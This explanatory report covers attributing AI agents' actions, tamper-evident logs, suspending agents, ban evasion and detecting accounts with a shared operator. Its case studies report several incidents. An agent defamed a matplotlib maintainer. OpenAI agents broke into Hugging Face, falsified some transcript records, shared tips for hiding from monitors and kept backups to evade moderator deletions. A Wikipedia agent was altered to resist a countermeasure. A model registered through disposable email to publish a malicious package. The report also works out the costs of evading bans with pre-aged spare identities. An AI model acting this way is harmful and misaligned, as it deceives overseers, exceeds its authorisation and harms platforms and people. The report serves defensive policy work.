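A list of actions also doesn't show why the instance took them. Ines, Basket or the kettle's seller could have caused the review, and to find out which, the investigator needs everything the instance read: Ines's messages, Basket's standing instructions and the product page as it looked that day. If the seller has since removed a hidden sentence from the page, Basket's copy may be the only evidence of it.

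An anonymous operator is harder to trace. The shop may have only an email address, while the hosting company and the AI laboratory may know who pays for their services. These companies will rarely give the shop a customer's name just because it asks, so the shop may need a court order, which is seldom worth the cost for one review.

### Records that are hard to deny or alter

Basket could deny that its agent posted the review. If the agent proved its identity with a secret that the shop also knows, the denial is hard to rebut, because the shop could have written the request itself. A digital signature that covers the review's text and star rating is better evidence, since it requires Basket's private key. Security engineers call this property non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny what it signed. To preserve the evidence, the shop has to keep the whole signed request and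 a copy of the public key, which Basket may later remove from its website. Basket can still claim that somebody stole its private key.

Even when messages are signed individually, an operator can delete awkward entries from its own log. A tamper-evident log makes such deletions easier to detect because each entry includes a hash of the previous one. If anyone changes or deletes an entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it.

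However, an operator that controls both the log and the signing key can rebuild the chain. Suppose Basket changes entry 400 of 1,000. It can recompute and sign the 600 later entries almost instantly, and the new version will look consistent. The shop can expose the change if it kept the original hash of entry 700, because the rebuilt entry has a different one. It could not detect a change to entry 800, because a hash held by an outsider protects only the entry it belongs to and the entries before it.

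Booth and colleagues listed tamper-proof logging and non-repudiation for agents among their open questions in February 2026. One detailed proposal comes from Hood (2026), in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, an individual draft for a new agent protocol that has no formal standing at the IETF and was due to expire on 3 December unless renewed. Applied to the review, its identifiers would be:

- **Agent-ID and Owner-ID:** KettleFinder, and Basket as the party accountable for it. Both stay the same for the agent's lifetime.
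- **Session-ID and Task-ID:** the agent's conversation with Ines, and the job of buying and reviewing a kettle.
- **Request-ID and Response-ID:** one particular request and the answer to it.
- **Evaluation-ID and Decision-ID:** a check of the action against the rules in force, and the verdict, such as "permit" or "deny".
- **Action-ID:** the posting of the review.
- **Audit-ID:** a hash of the signed record that contains all the others, together with the agent's previous Audit-ID.

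Another optional field names the person who delegated the request, in this case Ines. The Decision-ID would be especially useful to the shop because it leads to a signed explanation of why the system allowed the review.

Under this design, the side that answers a request signs the record. The shop's system would sign a record of accepting the review. When KettleFinder reported back to Ines, it would sign a second record that refers to the shop's. The second record is better evidence against Basket, but Basket and Ines hold it, so the shop would have to ask for it.

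Hood concedes that the chain gives no protection if someone steals an agent's signing key. The draft treats records as suspect only from the moment the agent's identity is revoked, so anything the thief signed before then would still count as genuine. It also treats every gap in the chain as evidence of forgery or omission, which seems too strict because a crash could also leave a gap.

### The matplotlib agent and its anonymous operator

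In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, closed the proposal. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026) reports that the account responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh for prejudice.

The attack was easy to trace to an account, because the account posted the link itself. There was also good evidence that an agent ran the account. Willison noticed a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile, a theme associated with OpenClaw. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an interview with Shambaugh, mentions 59 hours of continuous activity on GitHub, which one person could hardly have kept up. But a person could still have written or ordered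 the blog post during that time.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from different companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) preserves Shambaugh's post about the operator's message.

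Most public information about the operator therefore comes from the operator. A person can prove control of an agent by posting from its account, but this does not reveal the person's name or establish who decided on the attack. The agent's full log would help establish who decided, but the operator controls it and could edit it before publication. The AI companies' records would be more independent, but an investigator would have to collect them from several companies and put them in order.

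### Which of 1,200 agents did it?

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. One company ran all the agents, so the difficulty was working out which of them had done what. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes how three outside researchers traced the actions to individual agents.

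The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files under names they chose themselves. The researchers tested how well they could trace these by drawing 100 messages at random and having AI agents search about 1,300 transcripts for the action that produced each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, leaving one unexplained.

This depended on having nearly all the transcripts. With an earlier set of about 285, the researchers had traced only three of 15 messages about the attack to their authors, and a closer search by OpenAI raised that to six. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of AI computing, which OpenAI provided free.

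The names agents chose were a fairly good but not fully reliable guide to who wrote each message. METR at first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage, but it was an agent's name. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. Some agents then began publishing public keys and signing their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the text messages on the board. A signature linked a message to whoever had first published the key under that name, but nothing earlier confirmed who that was. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

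Even the transcripts were not entirely reliable. In at least 96 of them, or about 7%, agents had made the record of a command or its result differ from what happened. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but acknowledges that more careful uses would have been harder to notice. Restarts had also erased some activity, and one agent found messages it did not remember sending. An operator should log activity with a separate system that the agents cannot access.

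Most individual actions had no recorded time either. The researchers estimated times from moments when an agent checked a clock. In tests against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was around nine hours.

Motives were harder to establish. AI agents read the transcripts, including the written reasoning, of 100 agents that had joined the attack in its busiest hour, and tagged every reason they found:

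| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these tags carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, was also one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The figures still suggest that interest in the scoring program was very common, but I would put little weight on the smaller numbers.

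 An outside platform would normally have neither the transcripts nor the reasoning, and would need the operator's cooperation to get this far.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

The agent that carries out a harmful step may not be the one that initiated it. METR randomly sampled 30 of the OpenAI agents and found that nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent, sometimes passed through other agents.

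*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can find the source of a problem in such logs. It used logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. A model then read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

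*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by having the model propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. It found the step that caused the failure in about 47% of logs from automatically generated teams of agents and 29% of logs from hand-built teams. Today's models would probably do better. Even so, a platform should use such a result to decide which part of a log a person reads first, not whom to suspend.

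METR's much higher success rate is consistent with these studies because the tasks differed. METR's researchers were looking for the author of a known message, so they could search for its text. The academic studies involved finding the cause of a failure, which requires judging what would have happened otherwise. Their logs also came from agents that failed by mistake. Finding the cause would be harder if an agent had tampered with its own log.

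### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even a complete technical record may not settle who is legally responsible. The leading American case is Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome. According to National Law Review, Perplexity chose not to send a user agent string that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it.

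Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a ban that applies while the case continues. She found that Perplexity had probably broken both laws by entering password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the ban never took effect because stays suspended it during the appeal.

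The main question in the appeal was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reports that at the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. But on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction, holding that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person" under the federal law and that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. The Indian Express describes the ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

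The software's design was central to this result. According to the opinion, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon. Amazon's own logs would presumably also have pointed to the customer, since the requests came from the customer's computer and account.

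According to National Law Review, the outcome could change if, for example, the provider's own servers contact the website or the agent acts without a specific instruction. Both could apply to Basket, since its servers contact the shop directly and Ines never asked for a review. Basket could therefore be the party that accessed the shop's computers, even though its customers might notice little difference between its agent and Perplexity's.

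Lawyers disagree about how far this approach will work. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) welcomes the ruling as a better precedent than the one it replaced. In comments on the post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that courts will now have to examine exactly how much each provider does for its users. He expects inconsistent results and high legal costs because nobody knows where the limit is.

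The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent. But the court treated those people as the ones who accessed the site, which leaves them exposed in another way. It noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so Amazon could perhaps pursue customers who break them. The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on different facts or under other laws, such as those on civil wrongs.

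On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling concerned only the temporary ban, and the lawsuit went back to the lower court.

### Liability and blame

Technical attribution establishes which agent acted and what led it to act. Legal attribution depends on the relevant law or contract, so the same facts can make the user responsible for access and the company for damage. Moral attribution concerns who deserves blame. If a hidden sentence on the product page caused the kettle review, the seller deserves most of the blame, even if Basket has to repair the agent.

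The matplotlib case prompted an argument that operators deserve less blame than people assume. The argument appears in a text written in an agent's voice, in the post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on Shambaugh's own site, The Shamblog. According to the text, an employer can retrain or dismiss a person who misbehaves, but an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions, and the operator's advice not to waste effort on arguments came only after the attack.

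This is a weak excuse, because an operator can switch an agent off, limit what it may publish or approve its posts in advance. If an agent is hard to correct afterwards, its operator has more reason to take these precautions before letting it interact with strangers. Still, ordering an attack is different from failing to prevent one. A platform can require both kinds of operator to stop the agent at once, and penalize their other accounts only when it has evidence of intent or repeated carelessness.

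## Suspending an agent and keeping it from returning under another identity

The operator of a suspended agent can bring it back by regaining access to the old account, for example with a key the platform failed to revoke, or by registering the agent under a new name. Both are ban evasion, but a new name also leaves the bad record behind, so the operator has little reason to behave better next time.

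### Why free names make newcomers suspect

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, used game theory to study what happens when people can change their names freely. In each round of their model, players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. Everyone can look up the past behavior recorded under each name, and newcomers replace some of the players after every round.

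If players cannot change their names, a mild rule keeps almost everyone honest. Players cooperate with everybody except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and avoid that loss. Threatening to end all cooperation after a single offence would still deter cheating, but one malicious player or one mistaken click would then end cooperation for everyone.

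Distrusting newcomers works better. Under a rule that Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate with established players, who often cheat them in return. Anyone who takes a new name therefore risks being cheated for a round, so people prefer to keep their old one. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, the average payoff falls from 1 point to about 0.95. They prove that no stable rule does noticeably better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. The average loss is small, but it falls on newcomers, most of whom have never cheated anyone.

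They also describe an online support group of about 400 members for parents of premature babies. After an impostor deceived the group for months, members agreed to let a coordinator check that they were parents of premature babies. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argue that such problems come from identities that people can throw away, and that anonymity gets too much of the blame. A lasting pseudonym can keep someone accountable without revealing a real name. They proposed in-person events at which each person would receive exactly one pseudonym.

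### When misconduct pays

A simple condition applies this reasoning to a platform that puts new agents on probation. Let *g* be what an operator gains from misconduct that gets its agent suspended. Let *c* be the price of a new identity, *k* the number of days on probation, and *d* the earnings that the operator loses on each of those days because of the restrictions. Misconduct pays when

*g* > *c* + *kd*

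If a new identity costs $0.01 and probation lasts 30 days at a loss of $2 a day, the right-hand side is $60.01. A suspension then outweighs the gain from a fake review worth $5, but not from a $200 fraud. Without probation, any offence worth more than a cent would be profitable. The condition also assumes that the platform catches every offence. If it catches only half, the average penalty halves, and offences worth more than about $30 become profitable.

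Honest newcomers go through the same probation. If 1,000 of them join in a month, they lose $60,000 in total. This loss is the social cost of pseudonyms being easy to replace.

An operator of many agents can avoid most of this cost by preparing replacements in advance. Friedman and Resnick's players use one name at a time, so they start paying dues only after they give up the old name. An operator can register spare agents today and let them finish probation while the main agent goes on earning. Suppose that each spare needs two cents of computing a day to look active:

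| | Replacement registered after the suspension | Spare aged in advance |
|---|---|---|
| New identity | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Earnings lost during probation | $60.00 | None |
| Computing to keep a spare active for 30 days | None | $0.60 |
| Misconduct pays above | $60.01 | $0.61 |

With 30 spares at different stages of probation, the operator can lose one agent a day and replace it the same day. The $5 fake review now brings a profit of $4.39. Extending probation to 90 days hardly helps, because a spare would still cost only $1.81, while an honest newcomer would lose $180.

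The platform therefore needs a penalty that the operator cannot avoid by running the waiting periods of several identities at the same time. It could require a deposit that the operator forfeits if the platform suspends the agent for misconduct. With a $60 deposit, misconduct again has to be worth more than $60, however many spare identities the operator has, and 30 spares tie up $1,800. Deposits have the same weakness as the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick analyse, which is that an amount large enough to deter wealthy participants keeps poor ones out. In their example, a dollar matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a wealthy one.

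Limiting the number of agents burdens honest operators less. The model rule proposed earlier allows five accounts per operator, so an operator with one suspended account has at most four spares. A suspension that covers the operator stops those too.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can get only once in a given community, an early form of the personhood credential. A suspended holder then cannot buy a replacement or create one and let it age. The platform still has to decide whether the pseudonym covers, for example, one kind of auction, everything on eBay, or auctions on every site. Broader coverage makes a suspension harder to escape, but it has the same privacy drawback as an agent ID that works across sites.

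### When is it still the same agent?

A platform can enforce a suspension only if it can decide whether a new arrival is the agent it suspended. It cannot decide this from the software alone, because an operator can replace every part of it.

| What changes | Is it still the same agent? | What the platform should do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes | Keep the suspension, since an operator can switch models overnight |
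| Memory | Yes | Keep the suspension, or deleting a file would end it |
| Keys | Yes, if the operator confirms the new key | Move the whole record to the new key |
| Instructions or tools | Yes, but the cause of the misconduct may be gone | Lift the suspension if it was for a fault that the operator has repaired |
| Operator | The agent keeps its record, but the party in control is new | Put the agent on probation and keep the old operator suspended |

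Who controls an agent matters most in deciding whether a suspended agent has returned, because the controller can change everything else about it. Suppose the shop suspends KettleFinder because Basket, the company that controls it, told the agent to praise partners' goods. Basket then installs another model, clears the memory, creates new keys and calls the result PotFinder. PotFinder may have no technical component in common with KettleFinder, but Basket can still give it the same order, so the shop should treat it as the suspended agent returning.

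If Basket instead sells KettleFinder to an unrelated company, the software may be identical, but the party that gave the order no longer controls it. The shop cannot take Basket's word that the buyer is unrelated, since it could be a friend or a shell company. Probation under the new operator gives the shop time to find out.

If an outsider misled KettleFinder, the model rule limits the suspension to that one account. But the shop still needs to keep out any copy of the agent that has the same weakness, under any name.

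Honest operators also change identifiers. A careful company replaces its signing keys regularly, and it can use the old key to sign a statement naming the new one. If a thief may have the old key, the operator should confirm the change through its registered contact details instead, because the thief could use the old key to name a key of their own. An operator can also declare one agent the successor to another, such as version 4 replacing version 3, and the record carries over. Similarly, eBay users in the late 1990s could change their names, but their feedback followed them. Friedman and Resnick point out that a user could still register again from a new email address and leave the feedback behind.

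A platform can permit a fresh start by agreeing to drop an old record, perhaps a year after the suspension. In the game with permanent names, a single round of punishment is enough to deter cheating, which gives some support for this policy. Long penalties are mainly a substitute for penalties that an offender can't escape by changing names. A change of identity becomes evasion when the operator hides the new identity's connection to an agent that is still suspended.

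### Old, borrowed and purchased identities

Changing a suspended account's password may not lock the agent out, because access tokens, open sessions, connected apps and backup copies of keys can all keep working. The platform should cancel these together. It should also put the agent's signing key on its own block list rather than wait for the operator to withdraw the key.

The platform should keep a suspended agent's name out of use. If it deletes the account and releases the name, the operator can register the name again with a clean history. A stranger could also take the name and receive messages and trust meant for the earlier agent.

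Borrowed accounts are harder to notice. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026), which reviews AI providers' terms of service, counts both lending an account and passing on its session cookie or access token as account sharing. It also covers relays, which let other people use an AI service through the relay operator's account. The operator may keep sole control of that account, so a customer can use it without holding its credentials.

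A suspended operator could send posts through somebody else's account in the same way, and the login would look normal to the platform. A rule against sharing passwords does not cover this. The account holder should be responsible for everything sent through the account, as the model rule requires, and should risk suspension for helping someone else evade a suspension.

Operators can also sell an identity together with its reputation. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Tadelis in which skilled traders sell their names to less skilled ones. Such sales make a good reputation less informative, but not worthless. A market in aged agents gives anyone who wants to evade a ban the advantage of the operator with 30 spares. A supplier who ages agents for 61 cents each could sell them for $2. The buyer would not have to wait for an agent to age, and any misconduct worth more than $2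 would be profitable.

A platform can reduce the value of such a purchase by restarting probation whenever an agent changes hands. Buyers and sellers will try to hide the sale by passing on the login, so the platform should look for sudden changes in payment details, contact address or subject matter. These changes don't prove a sale, but they are reasons to ask the registered operator to confirm that they still control the agent.

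### TomWikiAssist

One of the best-documented suspensions of an AI agent happened on English Wikipedia in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that an account of that name began editing in the first week of the month. The account worked on topics related to AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new articles. Volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

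The agent then replied that it was built with Claude, a family of models from the AI company Anthropic, and ran on OpenClaw. It also added a notice to its user page stating that an AI agent operated the account. An editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. According to ForkLog, an administrator known as Chaotic Enby blocked the account for breaking the rule against unregistered bots. The agent had never applied for approval. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that it later admitted it disliked the slow process.

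Blocked users on Wikipedia can normally still write on their own talk page, partly so that they can appeal. Less than a week after the block, Chaotic Enby used the agent's talk page to ask it what its purpose was. The agent answered at length a day later and named its alleged operator. Another editor posted the string again, this time without effect. That editor searched the project's public code on GitHub and found evidence that the operator had changed the agent between the two attempts.

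The agent then posted a complaint about the editor on its own talk page. It argued that the editor had insulted it, that the string amounted to harassment, and that the requests for its operator's identity were an attack on a private person. The block kept it from posting the complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked an uninvolved editor to post it there. It then lost access to its talk page as well.

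TomWikiAssist went on writing elsewhere after the block. In *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), a post on its own blog, it calls the block fair but objects to the questions that followed. The post does not mention the complaint. It says the operator set a general direction, the agent chose the articles, and the operator did not review the edits before they appeared. It also argues that Wikipedia's procedures assume someone "who persists across sessions". On Moltbook, the agent described the string and suggested ways around it.

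The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial technology company Covexent. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), he told a reporter that Wikipedia lacked important topics and that he thought the agent could add them. He called the block an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The blog posts are therefore poor evidence of what an agent does on its own after a suspension.

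None of these reports mentions a second Wikipedia account, so the suspension seems to have held. But the operator remained active and had apparently made the agent resistant to one of the editors' countermeasures. He could presumably have opened another account just as easily. Wikipedia forbids a blocked person to edit through other accounts, but editors can apply that rule to an agent only if they know who runs it. Here the agent had volunteered a name, but editors couldn't be sure it was right, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing a user's real identity.

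On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, and ignored warnings. The account stopped editing and was blocked. Editors cannot tell whether its operator gave up or moved to another account.

### Do blocked agents open new accounts?

AI developers have published little direct evidence on whether agents open new accounts by themselves after a suspension. An alignment assessment by Anthropic describes one of the closest incidents. During a hacking exercise, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 had access to the real internet by mistake. It decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, which required an account.

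Registration required an email address, and the model spent hundreds of actions trying to get one. It tried many email providers, then looked for a phone number to register with and cryptocurrency to pay for it. Eventually it found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It registered and published three versions of the package, which 15 outside systems installed. PyPI removed the package within an hour. The session ended while the model was preparing another one.

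The model was registering for the first time, so this was not ban evasion. But the incident suggests that a capable agent may treat a sign-up barrier as one more obstacle to its task, and that removing its work may not stop it. The setting was also unusual, because the model was under instructions to hack a fictional company, ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released products, and kept writing that the internet was simulated.

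In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic replayed parts of the session with a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction such as "do not return to this site" could lose its effect in the same way, so an operator whose agent has been suspended should also block the site in the software that runs the agent.

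Another agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer after he rejected its proposal, and Anthropic (2026) treats the case as a real-world warning sign. Like TomWikiAssist, that agent fought back openly under its existing name. This may reflect which cases become public more than how agents behave, since an agent that quietly returned under a new name would attract much less attention.

OpenAI's agents tested moderation on a much larger scale in May and June 2026. They used DSEWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, to exchange messages, including tips on cheating and hiding from human monitors, according to Fortune (2026). Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names the agents had given themselves. That is about five messages per name, so blocking any one name would have had almost no effect.

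According to Willison, a moderator cleaned up the first pages on 2 June. Two weeks later activity rose sharply, with about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June the agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a last burst at the start of July, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down. The moderator was deleting pages, not suspending accounts, and the agents adapted within days. If Willison's guess is right, the operator took one day to stop activity that the moderator had been unable to stop.

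### Research on detecting evasion

Research on ban evasion began with human users. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) studied 8,551 pairs of banned Wikipedia accounts and their replacements. The replacements tended to resemble the banned accounts in their usernames, the pages they edited and their writing style. Several of these clues are weaker for agents, because an operator can ask for a different name and style each time. The choice of pages or products may remain a useful clue for longer, because a seller who wants better ratings for a kettle has to target the same kettle again.

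*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) tested bans on AI agents in a simulated social platform where malicious agents tried to defraud others. A monitoring model scored each agent's risk from 0 to 1 based on its public posts and comments, and removed agents that scored above a threshold. When the malicious agents ran on the model DeepSeek-V3, the fraud success rate fell from 15% to 3% across the population and from 45.8% to 6.7% across conversations. The monitor found 74.5% of the malicious agents and flagged no innocent ones.

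These figures describe bans without replacements. Suppose an operator starts with 100 malicious agents and replaces every one that the monitor removes. If each new batch faces the same 74.5% risk and the survivors stay undetected, about 26 remain after the first round of bans, 45 after the second and 59 after the third. To prevent this buildup, the platform has to connect the replacements to the operator or make each one expensive.

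### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

A rule against returning can do serious harm when the suspension was a mistake. If no appeal works, the rule makes the mistake permanent, and extending the rule to the operator increases the harm. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts in error, and that often the only way to appeal is through more AI. People who lose accounts this way may reasonably see a new account as their only remedy.

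Slow appeals have a similar effect. Suppose a wrongly suspended agent normally earns $5 a day. With the earlier figures, a new identity costs its operator $60.01, or about 12 days of lost earnings. If the appeal takes longer than that, even an honest operator who is certain to win does better by evading the suspension, so this platform must decide appeals within about 12 days if it wants operators to use them.

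Agents can also overwhelm an appeals system. jaz (2026), who helps run the Mastodon server Toot Wales, described an agent that had tried to create an account there. The agent appealed its suspension by listing the activities that the server's policy prohibits and denying them all. It also emailed the help line. If 1,000 suspended agents each filed such an appeal and a volunteer spent 15 minutes on each, the work would take 250 hours.

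The platform can avoid this by hearing one appeal per operator, covering all the agents concerned. It is also better to hear from the operator, who has the logs, knows the instructions and can repair the agent. In the Wikipedia case, an appeal from Bryan Jacobs could have told the editors who had decided on the edits, which was their main question. An operator who wants to stay anonymous can appeal from the registered contact address or sign the appeal with the agent's key, so the platform does not need to demand a legal name.

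If the suspension applies to the operator, a new account does not get around it, and a successful appeal can restore every agent at once with its name and record. But one wrong decision against Basket could cut off thousands of customers. Stopping an agent should therefore be easier than suspending its operator. Wikipedia already separates these decisions to some extent. A single administrator could block TomWikiAssist, whereas Wikipedia's banning policy leaves most bans of editors to community consensus or to the Arbitration Committee, its elected panel for serious disputes.

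Other platforms could let one moderator stop an agent immediately and require a second person to review the evidence before the suspension extends to the operator. Someone who took no part in either decision should hear the appeal. Until the appeal is decided, the operator should not open replacement accounts, and the platform should keep the logs that both sides need.

This procedure fails when the platform does not know who the operator is, as with most agents on Moltbook. The platform can then suspend only the account, and only the difficulty of getting a new identity keeps the operator from returning. It can still require operators to register before they appeal. An honest operator with a valuable agent has good reason to do so, unlike an operator with 30 spare agents.

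## Finding accounts that share one operator

A limit of five agents per operator, or a suspension that covers all of an operator's agents, works only if the platform can tell which accounts share an operator. An operator who wants more accounts will register them under different names, so the platform has to infer the connection from what the accounts have in common. It can often find good evidence that two accounts share an operator, though Douceur's result means it can rarely prove that they don't.

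### What accounts can have in common

| Shared feature | What the method assumes | How an operator evades it | Who else may share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment source | Separate parties use separate cards or wallets | Prepaid cards, or wallets funded through intermediaries | Families, employees with a company card |
| Device | One computer serves one party | Virtual machines with different settings | Families, customers of a hosted browser service |
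| Network address | Separate parties connect from separate places | Residential proxies, hijacked computers | Households, offices, customers of one hosting service |
| Signing key | Nobody else has the private key | A new key for each agent | Customers of a service that signs for all of them |
| Timing | Unrelated accounts act at unrelated times | Random delays | Agents on the same default schedule |
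| Targets and votes | Few strangers pick the same obscure items | Spreading the votes over more accounts | People who follow the same topic |
| Wording | Strangers phrase things differently | A different persona for each agent | Agents built on the same model |
| Links to other accounts | Real users seldom befriend false accounts | Winning over real users | Newcomers with few links |

Shared resources are usually the best evidence, because an operator has to spend money or effort to avoid sharing them. Two accounts that sign with the same private key almost certainly have one operator, unless a service signs for many customers or somebody stole the key. Payments are nearly as useful. On ERC-8004, the Ethereum registry of agents, anyone can check whether the same source funded several reviewers' wallets.

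Network addresses are weaker evidence. Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues point out in *SybilGuard* (2006) that an attacker can take over unused blocks of addresses or use thousands of hijacked home computers, whose addresses may have nothing in common. They also note that an earlier defence, which grouped computers by their position in the network, could mistake everyone on a university campus for one party.

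### A co-voting example

Shared behaviour is useful if the platform knows how much of it to expect by chance. Suppose a site has 10,000 items, and two accounts each vote on 50 of them. If both choose at random, each of the first account's 50 items has a 50-in-10,000 chance of being among the second's. The expected overlap is

50 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.25 items

If the two accounts share 20 items, chance is not a plausible explanation. A small overlap is much weaker evidence, because a large site has so many pairs to compare. With 100,000 such accounts there are about 5 billion pairs, and roughly 10 million would share three or more items by chance.

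But people don't choose at random. If both accounts vote only on kettles, and the site lists 200 kettles, the expected overlap is 50 × 50 / 200 = 12.5 items. About one pair in 200 would then share 20 or more by chance. Among 1,000 such accounts, each with a different operator, that is about 2,500 pairs. If the site lists only 100 kettles, the expected overlap is 25, so 20 in common is fewer than expected. The platform therefore has to compare two accounts with others that follow the same topic, and give more weight to items that few people vote on.

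A search for accounts that share an operator also has to allow for how active the accounts are. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) looked for coordinated channels on the messaging service Telegram. In their first tests, large news channels looked more suspicious than the false ones, because channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. They corrected this by dividing the number of matching posts by the square root of the product of the two channels' post counts. Two channels with 400 posts each and 40 matches then score 0.1, while two with 40 posts each and 20 matches score 0.5.

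An operator with enough accounts can avoid large overlaps between accounts' targets. Suppose it wants 100 false votes on each of 20 products. With only 100 accounts, every pair shares all 20 targets. With 1,000 accounts and a random choice of 100 for each product, a pair shares 0.2 targets on average, which looks like chance. The platform would have to notice that many weakly connected accounts concentrate their votes on the same 20 products.

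### Errors in the test itself

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, shows how easily a statistical test can falsely detect coordination. The data came from DSEWiki, the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. The test counted pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within a set time. It then shuffled the agents' names at random many times to see how high the count would be by chance.

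The first run seemed to find coordination that chance would produce only about once in 2,000 tries, because the program had discarded all pairs by the same agent before the test began. The real data therefore reached the maximum possible score, 2,286,667 pairs out of 2,286,667. In the corrected test, different agents made 88.55% of the 27,162 pairs, less than chance would produce. The main pattern was single agents making several edits in a row.

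Busy pages also inflated the number of pairs. Adding eight general pages, such as the wiki's welcome page, raised it from 27,162 to 556,513. A best-selling product would distort a co-voting test in the same way, so a platform should leave such items out when it compares pairs.

The agents on the wiki were OpenAI's and exchanged messages, yet the corrected result showed no excess of edits by different agents. Failing to find coordination is therefore poor evidence that accounts have different operators.

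### Wording and timing after a rewrite

Platforms rarely know which accounts belong to a campaign, so they can't easily measure how many a detector misses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by creating their own campaigns. They had a language model run groups of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels and inserted the posts into real data from up to 195 Telegram channels. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover. In most campaigns, each also published four posts that promoted a fictional story.

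The results below use AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector looks for | Easy campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts in the same two minutes | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
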